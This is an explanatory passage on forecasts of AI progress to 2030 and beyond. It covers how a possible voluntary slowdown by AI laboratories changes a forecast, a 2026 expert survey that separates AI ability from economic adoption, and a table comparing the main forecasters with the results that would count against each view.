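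Two forecasts can differ because one assumes that nobody slows AI development and the other includes the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall forecast is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Someone else could report 30% for 2027 without disagreeing with her about the technology.

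A slowdown in AI development is a real possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for all leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* dates the call to 12 September, during METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. The call evidently had not slowed Anthropic's development by the end of October.

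A pause of a year or two would matter a great deal to a forecast of 2027 and very little to one of 2050. A slowdown could explain a difference of decades only if it lasted for decades and many countries enforced it.

### Ability and adoption

Some people who sound sceptical about AI are really talking about what employers will do with it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the two things separately. Participants read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the probability that each would be the best match:

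- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

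An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. Karger and colleagues told participants to ignore whether AI would be adopted, since laws or habits might delay its use.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet they expected fairly modest effects even from the rapid scenario, with the economy growing by 3.5% a year and the share of American adults in the labour force falling from 62% now to 55% in 2050. All the expert groups together attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

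Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. So a forecast that most people will still have jobs in 2050 is no evidence that the forecaster expects weak AI. The finding doesn't explain the disagreement about HLMI, which is a question about ability alone.

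### The main forecasts compared

The last column of this table gives results that would be hard to reconcile with each view. Most of the forecasters have not named such results themselves.

| Forecaster | Main assumption | Prediction for 2027 to 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is already speeding up research a great deal, and nobody deliberately slows it down | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 | Without a slowdown, companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028 |
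| Mowshowitz | Much the same, with more doubt about the size of the effect | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027; surprising if nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028 | The same |
| Ord | Further gains need much more compute | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Horizons keep doubling every three or four months through 2028 |
| Naam | Real work is a better guide than benchmarks | Agents remain far less capable at real research than forecasts from benchmarks suggest | The 80% horizon on real tasks inside AI companies starts to double every few months |
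| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | None stated | Even odds of an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030; AGI unlikely | AI outperforms strong professionals in most office jobs by 2030 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI needs a different method | Language models stay below human level | A system built around a language model learns new physical jobs as quickly as people do |

Some of these views are compatible. For example, Ord could be right about compute and Naam about real work, and LeCun could be right about language models even if another method succeeds in 2030.

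Two forecasts of different events can also both come true. A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need to do physical work, so one could arrive in 2027 and HLMI could still take until 2042, the survey's date. Progress in robotics would then have to stay slow for 15 years despite the help of such researchers. Someone who thinks these researchers would solve robotics within two or three years should expect HLMI around 2030.
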